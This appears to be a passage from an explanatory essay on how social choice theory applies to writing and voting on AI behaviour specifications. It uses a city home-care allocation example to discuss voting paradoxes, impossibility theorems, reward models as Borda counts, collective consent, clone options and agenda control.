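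The drafting may matter less than these examples suggest. The full list and the version cut to four criteria ranked about 90% of pairs of new responses the same way. However, those responses covered only 140 of the prompts, and the researchers had made them by rewriting the response that participants originally liked best. Drafters would probably have more influence over responses that differed more.

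### Checking the text against the cases

The same study measured how accurately written criteria predict people's judgements. For each prompt, the researchers produced two new versions of the favourite response, one revised to meet the participants' criteria and the other only to be clearer and more helpful. A total of 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, ranked these two and the original. When the criteria gave one response a higher score than another, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

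That is a modest result for criteria that people wrote about the same prompts, although some of the errors are unavoidable. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% the other, even a perfect summary of the group's opinion will be wrong about 40% of individuals. The criteria put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group's average ranking. A general principle such as "be fair" would probably do worse, because it has to cover thousands of prompts that its supporters never saw.

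The argument for written principles is that they give people something to read and argue about. The city could ask voters about cases alone, as the food charity did, but that charity's voters ended up with 23 models and no rule they could read. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes a similar point against ordinary feedback training, where the values come from many separate choices by paid raters that outsiders can't easily examine. People also don't need technical training to have an opinion about white lies, whereas Optimism's voters struggled with half-lives and logarithms. OpenAI adds that a published text helps people tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a mistake or a policy. It also argues that more intelligent models will still need one, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make.

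This defence is strongest when the text comes with cases. The Model Spec pairs many of its principles with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first questions whether the business is ethical. Someone who voted for "assume best intentions" might change her mind after reading that example, and she would be better informed if she read it before voting. The city could print the example of Ana and Ben beside the sentence about need, and say which of them would get the ten hours.

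The developer must then make the model behave as the text requires. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, since training can lag behind the document, produce unintended behavior or fail to cover unusual situations. In 2026 it released a set of tests that cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible, and it reports that newer models comply more often. It thinks most of the improvement is real but that a small part comes from judging older models by policies written after their release.

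A city could run a similar test after its vote. It would show the model and a sample of voters the same pairs of applicants, and ask the voters which applicant the approved sentence favours, regardless of their own preference. If most voters pick one applicant and the model picks the other, the developer needs to fix the model. If the voters split evenly over Ana and Ben, the sentence doesn't settle the case, and the residents have to vote again on what they mean by "need".

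## Counting votes over policies

Weights, example cases and written principles all lead to a policy, so the residents could skip them and vote on the policies themselves. The AI would forecast what each policy achieves, and the residents would rank the forecasts. This can work well with two goals, because a single weight describes every trade-off between them. Voters can then be ordered by the weight they prefer, and a majority opposes any move away from the middle voter's choice.

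Three goals don't line up like that. Suppose the city rates three policies from 1 (worst) to 3 (best) on each goal.

| Policy | Avoiding hospital stays | Helping the worst-off district | Keeping the same carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Nora cares only about hospital stays, Paul only about the worst-off district, and Iris only about keeping the same carer. Paul and Iris prefer Y to X, Nora and Iris prefer Z to Y, and Nora and Paul prefer X to Z. The majority preferences form a *cycle* even though each voter is consistent, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda count also produces a tie, with three points for each policy.

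The council could hold two votes in a row, but whoever set their order would choose the result. If the first vote is between X and Y, Y wins it but then loses to Z, so Z is chosen. If the first vote is between Y and Z, X is chosen in the end, and if it is between X and Z, Y is.

Voting on weights wouldn't help, because each voter wants as much weight as possible on their own goal. If the weights start at 34% for Nora's goal, 33% for Paul's and 33% for Iris's, Paul and Iris can outvote Nora and change them to 0%, 50% and 50%. Nora can then offer Paul 30%, 70% and 0%, which both of them prefer, and Iris can respond by offering Nora 50%, 0% and 50%. Whatever the division, two voters can gain by taking weight from the third, so a majority will always want to change it.

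Cycles can also occur without such symmetry. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, here with the options renamed.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 4 | P | R | Q |
| 9 | Q | R | P |
| 4 | R | P | Q |
| 2 | R | Q | P |

P beats Q by 12 to 11, Q beats R by 13 to 10, and R beats P by 15 to 8. The Borda count elects R with 25 points, against 24 for Q and 20 for P. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, here R, then counts again and elects P. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle at its narrowest victory, P's one-vote win over Q, and elects Q.

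### Two impossibility theorems

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting four conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that the voters might submit.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
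- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

Arrow's theorem states that, for a finite number of voters, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular voter prefers one option to another, so does the group, whatever everyone else wants.

Pairwise majority voting fails here because it produces a cycle. The Borda count never produces one, but it violates independence. If Nora moves Z from second place to last, Y leads X by four points to three instead of tying with it, even though no voter has changed her mind about X and Y.

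Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that a method without dictators or vetoers has to relax independence. So the city's ranking of two policies will sometimes depend on what people think of a third. Arrow's theorem doesn't show that this will happen often. It also doesn't apply if everyone's preferences line up along a single weight, because the method then doesn't have to handle every combination of rankings.

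The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to any voting method that picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, accepts every possible ranking, and lets each of at least three options win on some set of ballots. Unless such a method is a dictatorship, it is not strategyproof, meaning that in some situations a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

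If the council votes on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, honest voting leads to Z, Paul's last choice. If Paul pretends to prefer X to Y, X wins the first vote and then beats Z, so he gets his second choice.

To do this, Paul has to know how the others will vote, and the theorem doesn't establish how often anyone will do it. The theorem doesn't apply to the median method, which assumes single-peaked preferences. It also doesn't apply to a lottery like the one in DeepMind's investment game, because the outcome depends on chance, but a lottery might let one eccentric resident decide everyone's care.

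### Adding up utilities

Arrow's conditions deal only with rankings, so they leave out how much each voter cares. A theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper uses this information. Suppose each person judges gambles by their average utility to her, the group judges gambles in the same way, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and ranking policies by that sum can't produce a cycle.

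The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. With the numbers in the first table, every policy's total is 6. If Nora reports 30, 10 and 20 instead of 3, 1 and 2, X's total rises to 33, against 15 for Y and 24 for Z. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, since Nora would rank the policies and choose between gambles in the same way under either. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that the same problem arises when software infers what people want from what they do. Software can work out a person's *reward function*, a formula that scores each action in each situation, but a function with every score doubled would fit the person's behavior equally well.

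The city could rescale each person's numbers so that her worst policy scores 0 and her best scores 1. This imposes a common scale that treats Iris's wish to keep her carer as exactly as strong as Nora's fear of hospital, even if the wish is a mild preference and the fear keeps Nora awake at night.

Rescaling also violates independence. Suppose the city adds a policy W, which Nora scores at −7 on her original scale. Her rescaled scores for X, Z and Y become 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so she has little influence on the choice between them. If Paul and Iris place W just above their last choices, adding W breaks the three-way tie, and Y wins with 2.3 points against 1.9 for Z and 1.5 for X.

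### Ranking more policies than anyone could list

Alamdari and colleagues prefer to work with rankings, which stay the same when someone multiplies her numbers by ten. But a machine has far too many policies to rank. They treat its task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Their test case has only 243 states and six actions, but the number of policies that don't use chance has 190 digits.

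To get round this, they describe each policy by how often the system is in each state and takes each action. Suppose that under one policy, 70% of a resident's days are steady days without a visit, 10% are steady days with a visit, and 20% are unsteady days with a visit. The policy can be read off these *state-action frequencies*: visit on one steady day in eight and on every unsteady day. The average reward is also easy to calculate. If *d*(*s*, *a*) is the frequency of action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is a person's reward for it, her average reward is

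the sum over all states and actions of *d*(*s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*).

Someone who gives a steady day one point and subtracts 0.2 for each visit would score this policy at 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74.

The frequencies can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must balance, so that over the long run the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. The sets of frequencies that meet these conditions form a solid with flat sides, and each point in it represents a policy. A policy's rank for a voter is the share of the solid's volume taken up by policies she likes less, so a rank of 90% means she prefers it to 90% of the volume.

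In the simplest interesting case, the possible policies form a flat triangle. Suppose the city is one nurse short, so every day one of three districts misses its visits. A policy is then three percentages that add up to 100, one for each district's share of missed days, and each district wants its own to be as low as possible. A district that misses a share *x* of the days does better than it would under (1 − *x*)² of all policies. If each district misses a third of the days, each does better than it would under 4/9, or 44%, of all policies.

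Alamdari and colleagues adapt several voting methods to these ranks, and in the triangle they lead to very different results.

| Method | What it looks for | Result for the three districts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting at 80% | The policy with a rank of at least 80% for the most voters | Two districts rarely miss a visit, and the third misses at least 79% of days |
| Borda count | The highest sum of ranks | One district misses every day |
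| Proportional veto core | A policy that no group can veto | No district misses more than 42% of days |
| Quantile fairness | The highest possible rank for the least satisfied voter | Each district misses a third |

The Borda count does favor abandoning one district, which is alarming. That policy gets ranks of 0%, 100% and 100%, which add up to 200%, while equal treatment totals only 133%.

The *proportional veto core*, which Moulin proposed in 1981, gives every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. One district has a third of the voters, so it can veto the third of all policies it likes least, those under which it misses more than 42% of days. Two districts can block a policy if more than a third of all policies would be better for both. If a policy splits the missed days 42%, 42% and 16%, the two districts that miss 42% would block it, because 35% of all policies are better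 for both of them. To find a policy in the core, the algorithm lets each voter in turn remove the share of policies she likes least, then picks the policy with the highest total reward from those that remain.

Under quantile fairness, some policy always has a rank of at least 1/*e*, about 37%, for every voter, however many there are. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity achieves this, because any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a solid without dents leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the worst case with people who each want a different action, but with three such people, a policy can reach a rank of 56% for everyone. The example works if each person instead wants to avoid a different action, as the districts do.

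The guarantee is weak on its own, because everyone might still prefer most other policies, and the centre of gravity doesn't depend on what people want. The algorithm therefore raises the percentage until no policy reaches it for everybody. Each attempt is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly once they have estimated the volumes. Approval voting is easy to compute up to the 37% mark, since some policy satisfies everyone. Above 87.5% it is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Alamdari and colleagues suspect the Borda count is NP-hard too. Standard optimisation software still solved each of their examples in under ten minutes, after up to two hours of preparation.

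The researchers tested the methods on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. An unvisited warehouse can become risky and then have an accident. The simulated people cared about different warehouses and expressed their losses on very different scales. The researchers rescaled each person's results from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well.

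| Method | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approval voting at 80% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Approval voting at 90% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Maximising total reward gave one person almost no weight. But the experiment assigned people arbitrary reward scales and then judged the results on a common scale, so the two methods that use raw rewards were bound to do badly. The comparison leaves out a fairer alternative, which is to add up the rescaled rewards. If the different scales had reflected real differences in how much people stood to lose, ignoring them would also have been a mistake.

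The Borda count's good result should also be read with caution, given its effect on the three districts. To speed up the calculation, the researchers considered only policies that give every person at least her most common level of reward, which excludes the most lopsided policies from the start.

These methods aren't ready for the city's home care. Alamdari and colleagues say the methods need better algorithms to handle more than thousands of people, states and actions. If each of the 2,000 applicants can be in just three conditions, there are 3²⁰⁰⁰ states, so the city would first have to sort applicants into a few types. The researchers also conjecture that a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, which would mean that voters could sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. They expect this to be difficult if software infers rewards from behaviour, since voters would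 have to change how they live to mislead it.

### Deciding what to permit

A city may not need voters to find the best policy. It could ask which policies are acceptable and let officials or the AI choose among those. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, call this problem *collective consent*. Each voter says how much she likes each option and which ones she accepts. The result can be any number of options, including all of them or none. They propose three grounds for excluding an option:

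- Too few voters accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority.
- A clearly better option exists. If everyone accepts some option, for example, the city should not permit one that somebody rejects.

The second ground needs a precise test, and Dong and colleagues adapt the veto core to provide it. Suppose a group makes up a share *g* of the voters. It can block an option if both of these conditions hold:

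1. Every member of the group prefers the same set of other options to it, and that set contains more than 1 − *g* of all the options.
2. No member of the group accepts it.

Suppose ten residents vote on policies A to E, and A puts cameras in people's bedrooms. Seven residents accept A. The other three, who receive the care, reject it and rank it last. They are 30% of the voters, so they have to prefer more than 70% of the options to A in order to block it. They prefer four of the five, or 80%, so A is eliminated despite its large majority. If one of the three decides to accept A, the other two are only 20% of the voters and have to prefer more than 80% of the options to it. They prefer exactly 80%, so A stays.

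This veto protects minorities but doesn't guarantee that anyone accepts what remains. In an example from Dong and colleagues, three voters each reject and rank last a different policy, which the other two accept. All three also reject a fourth policy, which they rank second to last. Each voter can block her last choice because she prefers the other three policies to it. That leaves only the fourth policy, which all three reject.

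Dong and colleagues prefer the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares a group's size with the number of voters who accept the option, not with the whole electorate. Two residents against eight who accept A count as 25%, so they need to prefer more than 75% of the options to A, which they do, and they can now block the cameras. Any option that more than half of the voters reject fails. In the three-voter pattern, this version permits nothing. Dong and colleagues think a city might then reasonably use a weaker veto and permit the three policies that two voters accept.

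Doubling every group's veto would also exclude options that most voters reject, but an extra voter who rejects an option can then save it, because she enlarges the electorate and so shrinks the blocking group's share. The researchers found cases of this in 56 of their 60 elections about kidney patients. The approval-weighted version avoids this problem.

For the third ground, the researchers compare options two at a time. A voter counts in favour of an option if she accepts it and rejects the other, or if she rejects both but dislikes it less. An option survives if it can reach every other option through a chain of wins or ties. If at least one option is acceptable to everybody, only options acceptable to everybody survive. The researchers apply this test to the options that remain after the approval-weighted veto.

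They tried the methods on five datasets. One was CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which participants ranked chatbot answers and could also flag answers as unacceptable. Another contained surveys from real political elections. The kidney data gave 301 people's priorities, the Moral Machine data treated 137 countries as voters, and the last dataset consisted of 600 computer-generated elections. The table shows how often two simple methods went wrong on four of the datasets.

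| Dataset | Elections | Accepting whatever half the voters accept: a minority could have blocked a result | The basic veto: fewer than half accepted a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Politics | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the computer-generated elections, following what half the voters accept failed a minority 115 times. The approval-weighted veto had neither fault anywhere, but its definition guarantees this. It often permitted answers that some people rejected when other answers were acceptable to everyone. The combined method never did this, but it usually left only one or two of the 100 kidney patients to choose from.

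The data are better evidence of how often simple methods fail than of what people would consent to. Flagging was optional in CoVal, but the researchers counted every unflagged answer as accepted. For the kidney and Moral Machine data, they generated the acceptances from people's estimated preferences. They also assumed that people vote honestly, but a resident who wants to keep her veto has a reason to reject a policy she could tolerate. How much this matters is still an open question.

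### The vote inside feedback training

Many AI developers already count votes over a model's behaviour in ordinary feedback training. They use people's choices between answers to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model towards high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens when those people disagree.

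The usual reward model is the *Bradley–Terry* model. It predicts the share of people who prefer answer *i* to answer *j* with the formula that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ), where *p* is now *e*^*r* and *r* is an answer's reward. An answer's Borda score is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The model ranks answers by their Borda scores in the ideal case, where the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to every other answer and the model can give any answer any reward.

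The proof takes three steps:

1. At the best fit, raising or lowering one answer's reward slightly can't improve the predictions. Calculus shows that this happens only when the answer's average predicted share of wins equals its average actual share.
2. Its average actual share is its Borda score.
3. Its average predicted share rises with its reward, along the same curve for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

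Suppose 100 people compare a blunt, a tactful and an evasive answer. 55 people rank them in that order, and 45 rank them tactful, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the tactful answer wins an average of 72.5% of its comparisons (45% against blunt and 100% against evasive), while the blunt one wins 55%. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives rewards of about 1.52 for tactful, 0.99 for blunt and 0 for evasive. It predicts that 63% of people prefer tactful to blunt, when only 45% do. It also predicts that 82% prefer tactful to evasive, when all of them do. The two errors offset each other, so the predicted average for tactful is correct.

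Whether this is a fault depends on what people want from a vote. The Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to, which suits a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. Critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Routine data cleaning can change the voting method by accident. Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before they fit the model. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat. This is the *Copeland* method, and under it the blunt answer wins. Later training can also magnify small differences. In the ideal case, it multiplies how often the model gives each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where β sets the strength of the training. If the model gave the tactful and blunt answers equally often before this training, it would afterward give the tactful answer 1.7 times as often as the blunt one with β at 1,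 and 14 times as often with β at 5.

Real reward models differ from the ideal case. Developers have comparisons for only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and near-duplicates among those answers can change the scores. One network also has to score every answer, so a change that improves its predictions for one pair affects many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model which adds up weighted features of an answer can score answer A above answer B even when everyone prefers B, which the Borda count would never do.

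Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If people split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps that strongly dislike each other's choice. Distinguishing these cases takes more than one comparison per person, and two are enough under fairly mild assumptions. A developer could then favour answers with broad appeal over divisive ones.

A developer can also train a model without giving each answer a single score. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. In the ideal case, the model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose the blunt answer. The method also has the smallest worst-case loss of total utility among methods that use only such comparisons. If majorities form a cycle, the model picks among the answers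 at random, so it would choose each of X, Y and Z a third of the time. A chatbot can vary its answer from one conversation to the next, but a city that adopts one care policy for the year would have to draw lots.

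## Rules with many parts, and who writes the options

A city that compares whole policies has a list of single options, but a specification has many parts, and the obvious way to vote on them is one clause at a time. Suppose Nora, Paul and Iris vote on three additions to the home care specification.

| | Evening visits | Weekend visits | Guarantee of the same carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Yes | Yes | No |
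| Paul | Yes | No | Yes |
| Iris | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each clause passes by two votes to one, so the city adopts all three, even though nobody voted for that package. Each voter chose only two additions because adding all three would reduce everyone's basic hours, so they may all hate the result. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) describes an example by Lacy and Niou with the same ballots, in which all three voters rank the winning package last of the eight possible ones.

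In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed that when people vote on each clause separately, the winning package can be the one that the fewest voters chose. With four clauses, the opposite package can receive the most votes. Suppose three of 11 residents reject all four clauses, and the other eight form four pairs, each of which rejects a different clause and accepts the other three. Every clause passes by 6 to 5, even though no resident accepts all four and the most popular package, with three votes, is to reject them all.

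In a manuscript version, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker looked for the paradox in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County, where voters decided 28 propositions in November 1990. Nobody had voted for the winning combination, which is less surprising given that 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. Voters accepted the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% for none.

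But an unpopular package can still be a good compromise. Suppose a package gets one point for every clause on which a voter agrees with it and loses one for every disagreement. Brams and colleagues prove that the clause-by-clause winner always has the highest total. Here the full package gets one point each from Nora, Paul and Iris, for a total of three. Nora's favourite gets three points from her but loses one each from Paul and Iris, for a total of one. The full package is a sensible result if the clauses matter equally and don't affect each other, but it is a bad one here because the clauses compete for the same money.

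### Premises and conclusions

Clauses can also be logically connected. Suppose three councillors agree that the city should adopt Admissions if and only if both the AI's forecasts are reliable and preventing hospital stays matters most.

| | Forecasts are reliable | Hospital stays matter most | Adopt Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Second councillor | No | Yes | No |
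| Third councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. They prove that any method that works for every combination of consistent views, and treats all voters alike and all statements alike, will sometimes produce a group view that is contradictory, is incomplete or leaves out something that follows from it.

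The council could vote only on the premises and adopt Admissions, or vote only on the conclusion and reject Admissions without an agreed reason. Both methods treat the statements unequally. They also give power to whoever decides which statements count as premises, and people may disagree about that. For example, someone who is certain that Admissions is wrong may conclude that one of the premises is false.

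Another solution is to require larger majorities. With three statements, the council would accept only those that more than two thirds of the voters accept. Fewer than a third of the voters then reject each accepted statement, so at least one voter accepts all of them. If that voter's views are consistent, the accepted statements can't contradict each other. However, this rule leaves many questions undecided. In the table, every majority is exactly two thirds, so the council would decide nothing.

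The problem can also build up over time. Residents might vote in January to freeze the care budget, in June to add evening visits, and in September not to cut anything else. Each vote may reflect what most people want, but the developer can't write a specification that satisfies all three.

### When separate votes are safe

Clause-by-clause voting works best when preferences are *separable*, meaning that a voter's opinion on each clause doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. If Nora wants evening visits whether or not the city adds weekend visits, she can vote on evening visits without guessing the other results. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, note that if every voter has separable preferences, separate votes choose the Condorcet winner among the packages whenever there is one.

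Separability is hard to satisfy. With two yes-or-no clauses, only 8 of the 24 possible rankings of the packages are separable, and with three, only 384 of 40,320 are. Real preferences aren't drawn at random, so the true share may be much higher. People's preferences about which language the letters use, for example, probably don't depend on the rule for weekend visits. But clauses funded from the same budget nearly always interact.

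Separable preferences don't rule out a bad result either. Suppose each addition gives one point to each of the two residents who vote for it and takes three points from the third, whatever happens to the other additions. With the same ballots as before, every addition passes, and each resident gains two points and loses three, so all three would have been better off with no additions. This can happen even when nobody misunderstands anything or guesses wrongly, because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record that the loser on each addition loses more than the two winners together gain.

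### Packages, sequences and conditional ballots

Voting on whole packages avoids these results if voters can rank every package, but ten yes-or-no clauses make 1,024 packages, and 20 make more than a million. The city could ask each resident only for her favourite, but 21 residents might name 21 different packages. Brams and colleagues suggest approval voting or the Borda count over packages, and accept that ranking more than about eight packages could become a burden. Someone would then have to choose a shortlist, as Open Source Observer did for Optimism's voters.

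The city could also vote on one clause at a time and announce each result before the next vote. Suppose Nora, Paul and Iris have the rankings in Lacy and Niou's example, and always vote for what their favourite remaining package contains. If evening visits come first, they pass, then weekend visits pass, and then all three reject the guarantee of the same carer because adding it would produce the package they like least. Nora gets her favourite package. If weekend visits come first, Iris gets hers, and if the carer guarantee comes first, Paul gets his. Voting in sequence therefore avoids the package they all like least, but whoever chooses the first question determines which of the three gets their favourite.

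Voters also have to answer the early questions without knowing the later results. Lang and Xia give an example with three issues in which voters who assume the later votes will go their way end up with a package that every one of them ranks below half of the alternatives. The method is much safer if the clauses can be ordered so that each voter's opinion on a clause depends only on clauses the city has already decided. For example, the city can decide whether to have a minimum disability score before it decides what happens to people who fall below it. But if Rosa's view on evenings depends on weekends, and Tom's view on weekends depends on evenings, no order suits both.

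A *conditional ballot* lets voters answer everything at once. A resident could write that she wants evening visits, and that she wants weekend visits only if evening visits fail. With ten clauses, she has 19 boxes to fill in if each clause after the first depends on one earlier clause. If each depends on all the earlier ones, she has 1,023, which is no better than ranking packages. The ballot also doesn't record how much she cares about one clause compared with another, so it doesn't give a complete ranking of the packages. It is practical only when somebody has already worked out which few clauses interact.

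### Choosing metrics and thresholds together

Suppose the city wants residents to set the standards that its AI must meet before anyone uses it. Residents have to choose some metrics, such as the rate of false alarms, and a limit for each. Bachmann and colleagues note that social choice theory has methods for both tasks. Choosing a few metrics from a long list is *multi-winner voting*, which selects a set of options and can give different groups a fair share of the selections. Median methods suit the limits because extreme or dishonest answers have little influence on the result. But Bachmann and colleagues know of no previous work on choosing metrics and limits together, and call it an open problem.

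The trouble with Nora, Paul and Iris's ballots can come back here as numbers.

| | False alarms | Missed cases | Late decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident's limit | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Second resident's limit | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Third resident's limit | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Each resident is strict about two metrics and lenient about the third, perhaps because she knows that a system that makes few mistakes takes longer to decide. The median requirements are strict on all three. If no system can meet them, the city will use none, even if each resident would have been happy with some system on the market.

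Choosing the metrics first doesn't solve this, because someone may want to include late decisions if the limit will be 30% but not if it will be 5%. A cautious city could ask residents for the limits, check whether any available system meets them, and hold a second vote if none does. Residents would then know what they have to give up, but so would a supplier that prefers loose limits.

### Winning with copies

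Every method so far needs someone to write the options. Suppose 100 residents choose between Admissions (A) and Need (B), and 60 prefer A. A supporter of Need then proposes B′, a version of Need with a slightly lower cap on weekly hours. Everyone ranks B′ just below B.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A, B, B′ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, B′, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
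| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Under the Borda count, A would have beaten B by 60 points to 40, but adding a copy of B makes B win, even though no voter has changed her mind about A and B. The copy lets B's supporters rank A two places below B instead of one. With nine such copies, a minority of 10 could defeat a majority of 90, by 910 points to 900.

If only first places count, B's supporters would use the opposite trick and propose a copy of A to split its votes. When 35 of A's 60 supporters put A first and 25 put the copy first, B wins with 40 votes.

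Instant runoff resists both. In the first case it removes B′, which has no first places, and A beats B by 60 to 40. In the second it removes the copy of A, whose 25 votes pass to A. Ranked pairs also works, because a copy wins and loses against the same rivals as the original, so A still beats each of B and B′ by 60 to 40. Approval voting resists copies if people judge each option by itself, but not if they always mark their top two, since B would then get 100 marks and A 60.

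This resistance has to be weighed against a method's other faults. With the 21 ballots on home care, instant runoff would elect Need and eliminate Admissions, the Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs would elect Admissions. The protection may also fail if some voters rank another rule between B and B′, since real variants are rarely perfect copies.

Copies are a bigger danger for rules than for politicians, because anyone can make a new rule by changing a weight from 0.50 to 0.49. Near-duplicate answers can distort reward models in the same way. Halpern and colleagues therefore want a model to give near-identical answers nearly the same reward, and to keep the rewards of unrelated answers almost unchanged when someone adds another copy. A city could apply a similar test by running proposed rules on last year's applicants. If two rules divide the hours almost identically, the city could ask the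 rules' sponsors to merge them.

### Setting the agenda

Someone who controls both the proposals and their order can do much more. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when options vary along several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The conditions are weak, requiring only that each voter's preferences be continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences even within a small region. The chain can even end at an option that everyone likes less than some alternative.

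Suppose three districts share 100 hours, each cares only about its own share, and the chair puts one new proposal at a time to a vote against the last winner.

| | North | South | East | Unused | Districts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | |
| First proposal | 35 | 34 | 0 | 31 | North and South |
| Second proposal | 36 | 0 | 1 | 63 | North and East |
| Third proposal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | South and East |

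Every proposal wins by two votes to one, and at the end 97 of the 100 hours go to nobody. This works only if the voters don't look ahead and the chair can stop anyone else from making proposals. If South could propose going back to the start, all three would agree.

The result also holds only when there is more than one dimension. If the city votes on a single weight and preferences are single-peaked, no agenda can displace the middle voter's choice for long. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, even with several dimensions, majorities are much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere in the middle. That is reassuring for residents who differ by degrees over several weights, but less so for districts that want the same hours.

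Milder versions happen in real legislatures. In 1846, the US House of Representatives considered funding a settlement with Mexico and banning slavery in any land the country gained. According to a reconstruction that Brams and colleagues use, members preferred the money with the ban to the money alone (93 to 79), the money alone to no action (about 130 to 42), and no action to the money with the ban (107 to 65). In a cycle like this, the result depends on the order of the votes.

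### One author for every option

Optimism's votes on algorithms involved a simpler kind of agenda power, because one organisation wrote every option. According to Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process*, only contributors who had built metrics for Round 4 could propose an algorithm, and only Open Source Observer qualified. Optimism had also set the purpose of the two funding programmes, so the badgeholders' only binding choice was which of Open Source Observer's algorithms to use.

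One badgeholder objected on the forum that other applicants had been ignored, and that the change had moved power from those who allocate money to those who define the method: "The methodology picker now wields more influence than any other party." An organiser replied that Optimism couldn't test everything at once, that the code and data were open, and that it planned to let more people propose algorithms later. Open Source Observer's data lead said his team, which mainly worked on connecting large datasets, didn't want to be the only provider. He thought a contest between algorithms would make no sense until the underlying data had settled.

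That is a decent reason for having one author in a first season, and nothing in the thread suggests that Open Source Observer rigged the options. But even an honest author decides what voters can't choose, such as the flatter distribution one voter wanted. The voters also had little power to refuse all three options, since 22 approvals were enough for one to win.

The author also kept power after the vote, as the changes during the season showed. A revision needed another vote only if it would "substantially alter the strategic direction", and Open Source Observer could pause the algorithm if the median project's results swung too much. Optimism had planned to keep the weights private until the season ended, to stop projects from gaming them. If everything had stayed secret, badgeholders would have had to choose between descriptions alone, but the forum posts revealed some of the settings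 before the vote.

A city could let any 50 residents propose a rule and always keep the current one on the ballot. It might then receive 100 proposals, too many for most voters to read, and need a first round to shorten the list. If that round kept the five proposals with the most approvals, the 60 supporters of Admissions could fill all five places with versions of their rule. A proportional multi-winner method would give them about three places and leave two for supporters of Need.

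## Who votes, and how the voting method is chosen

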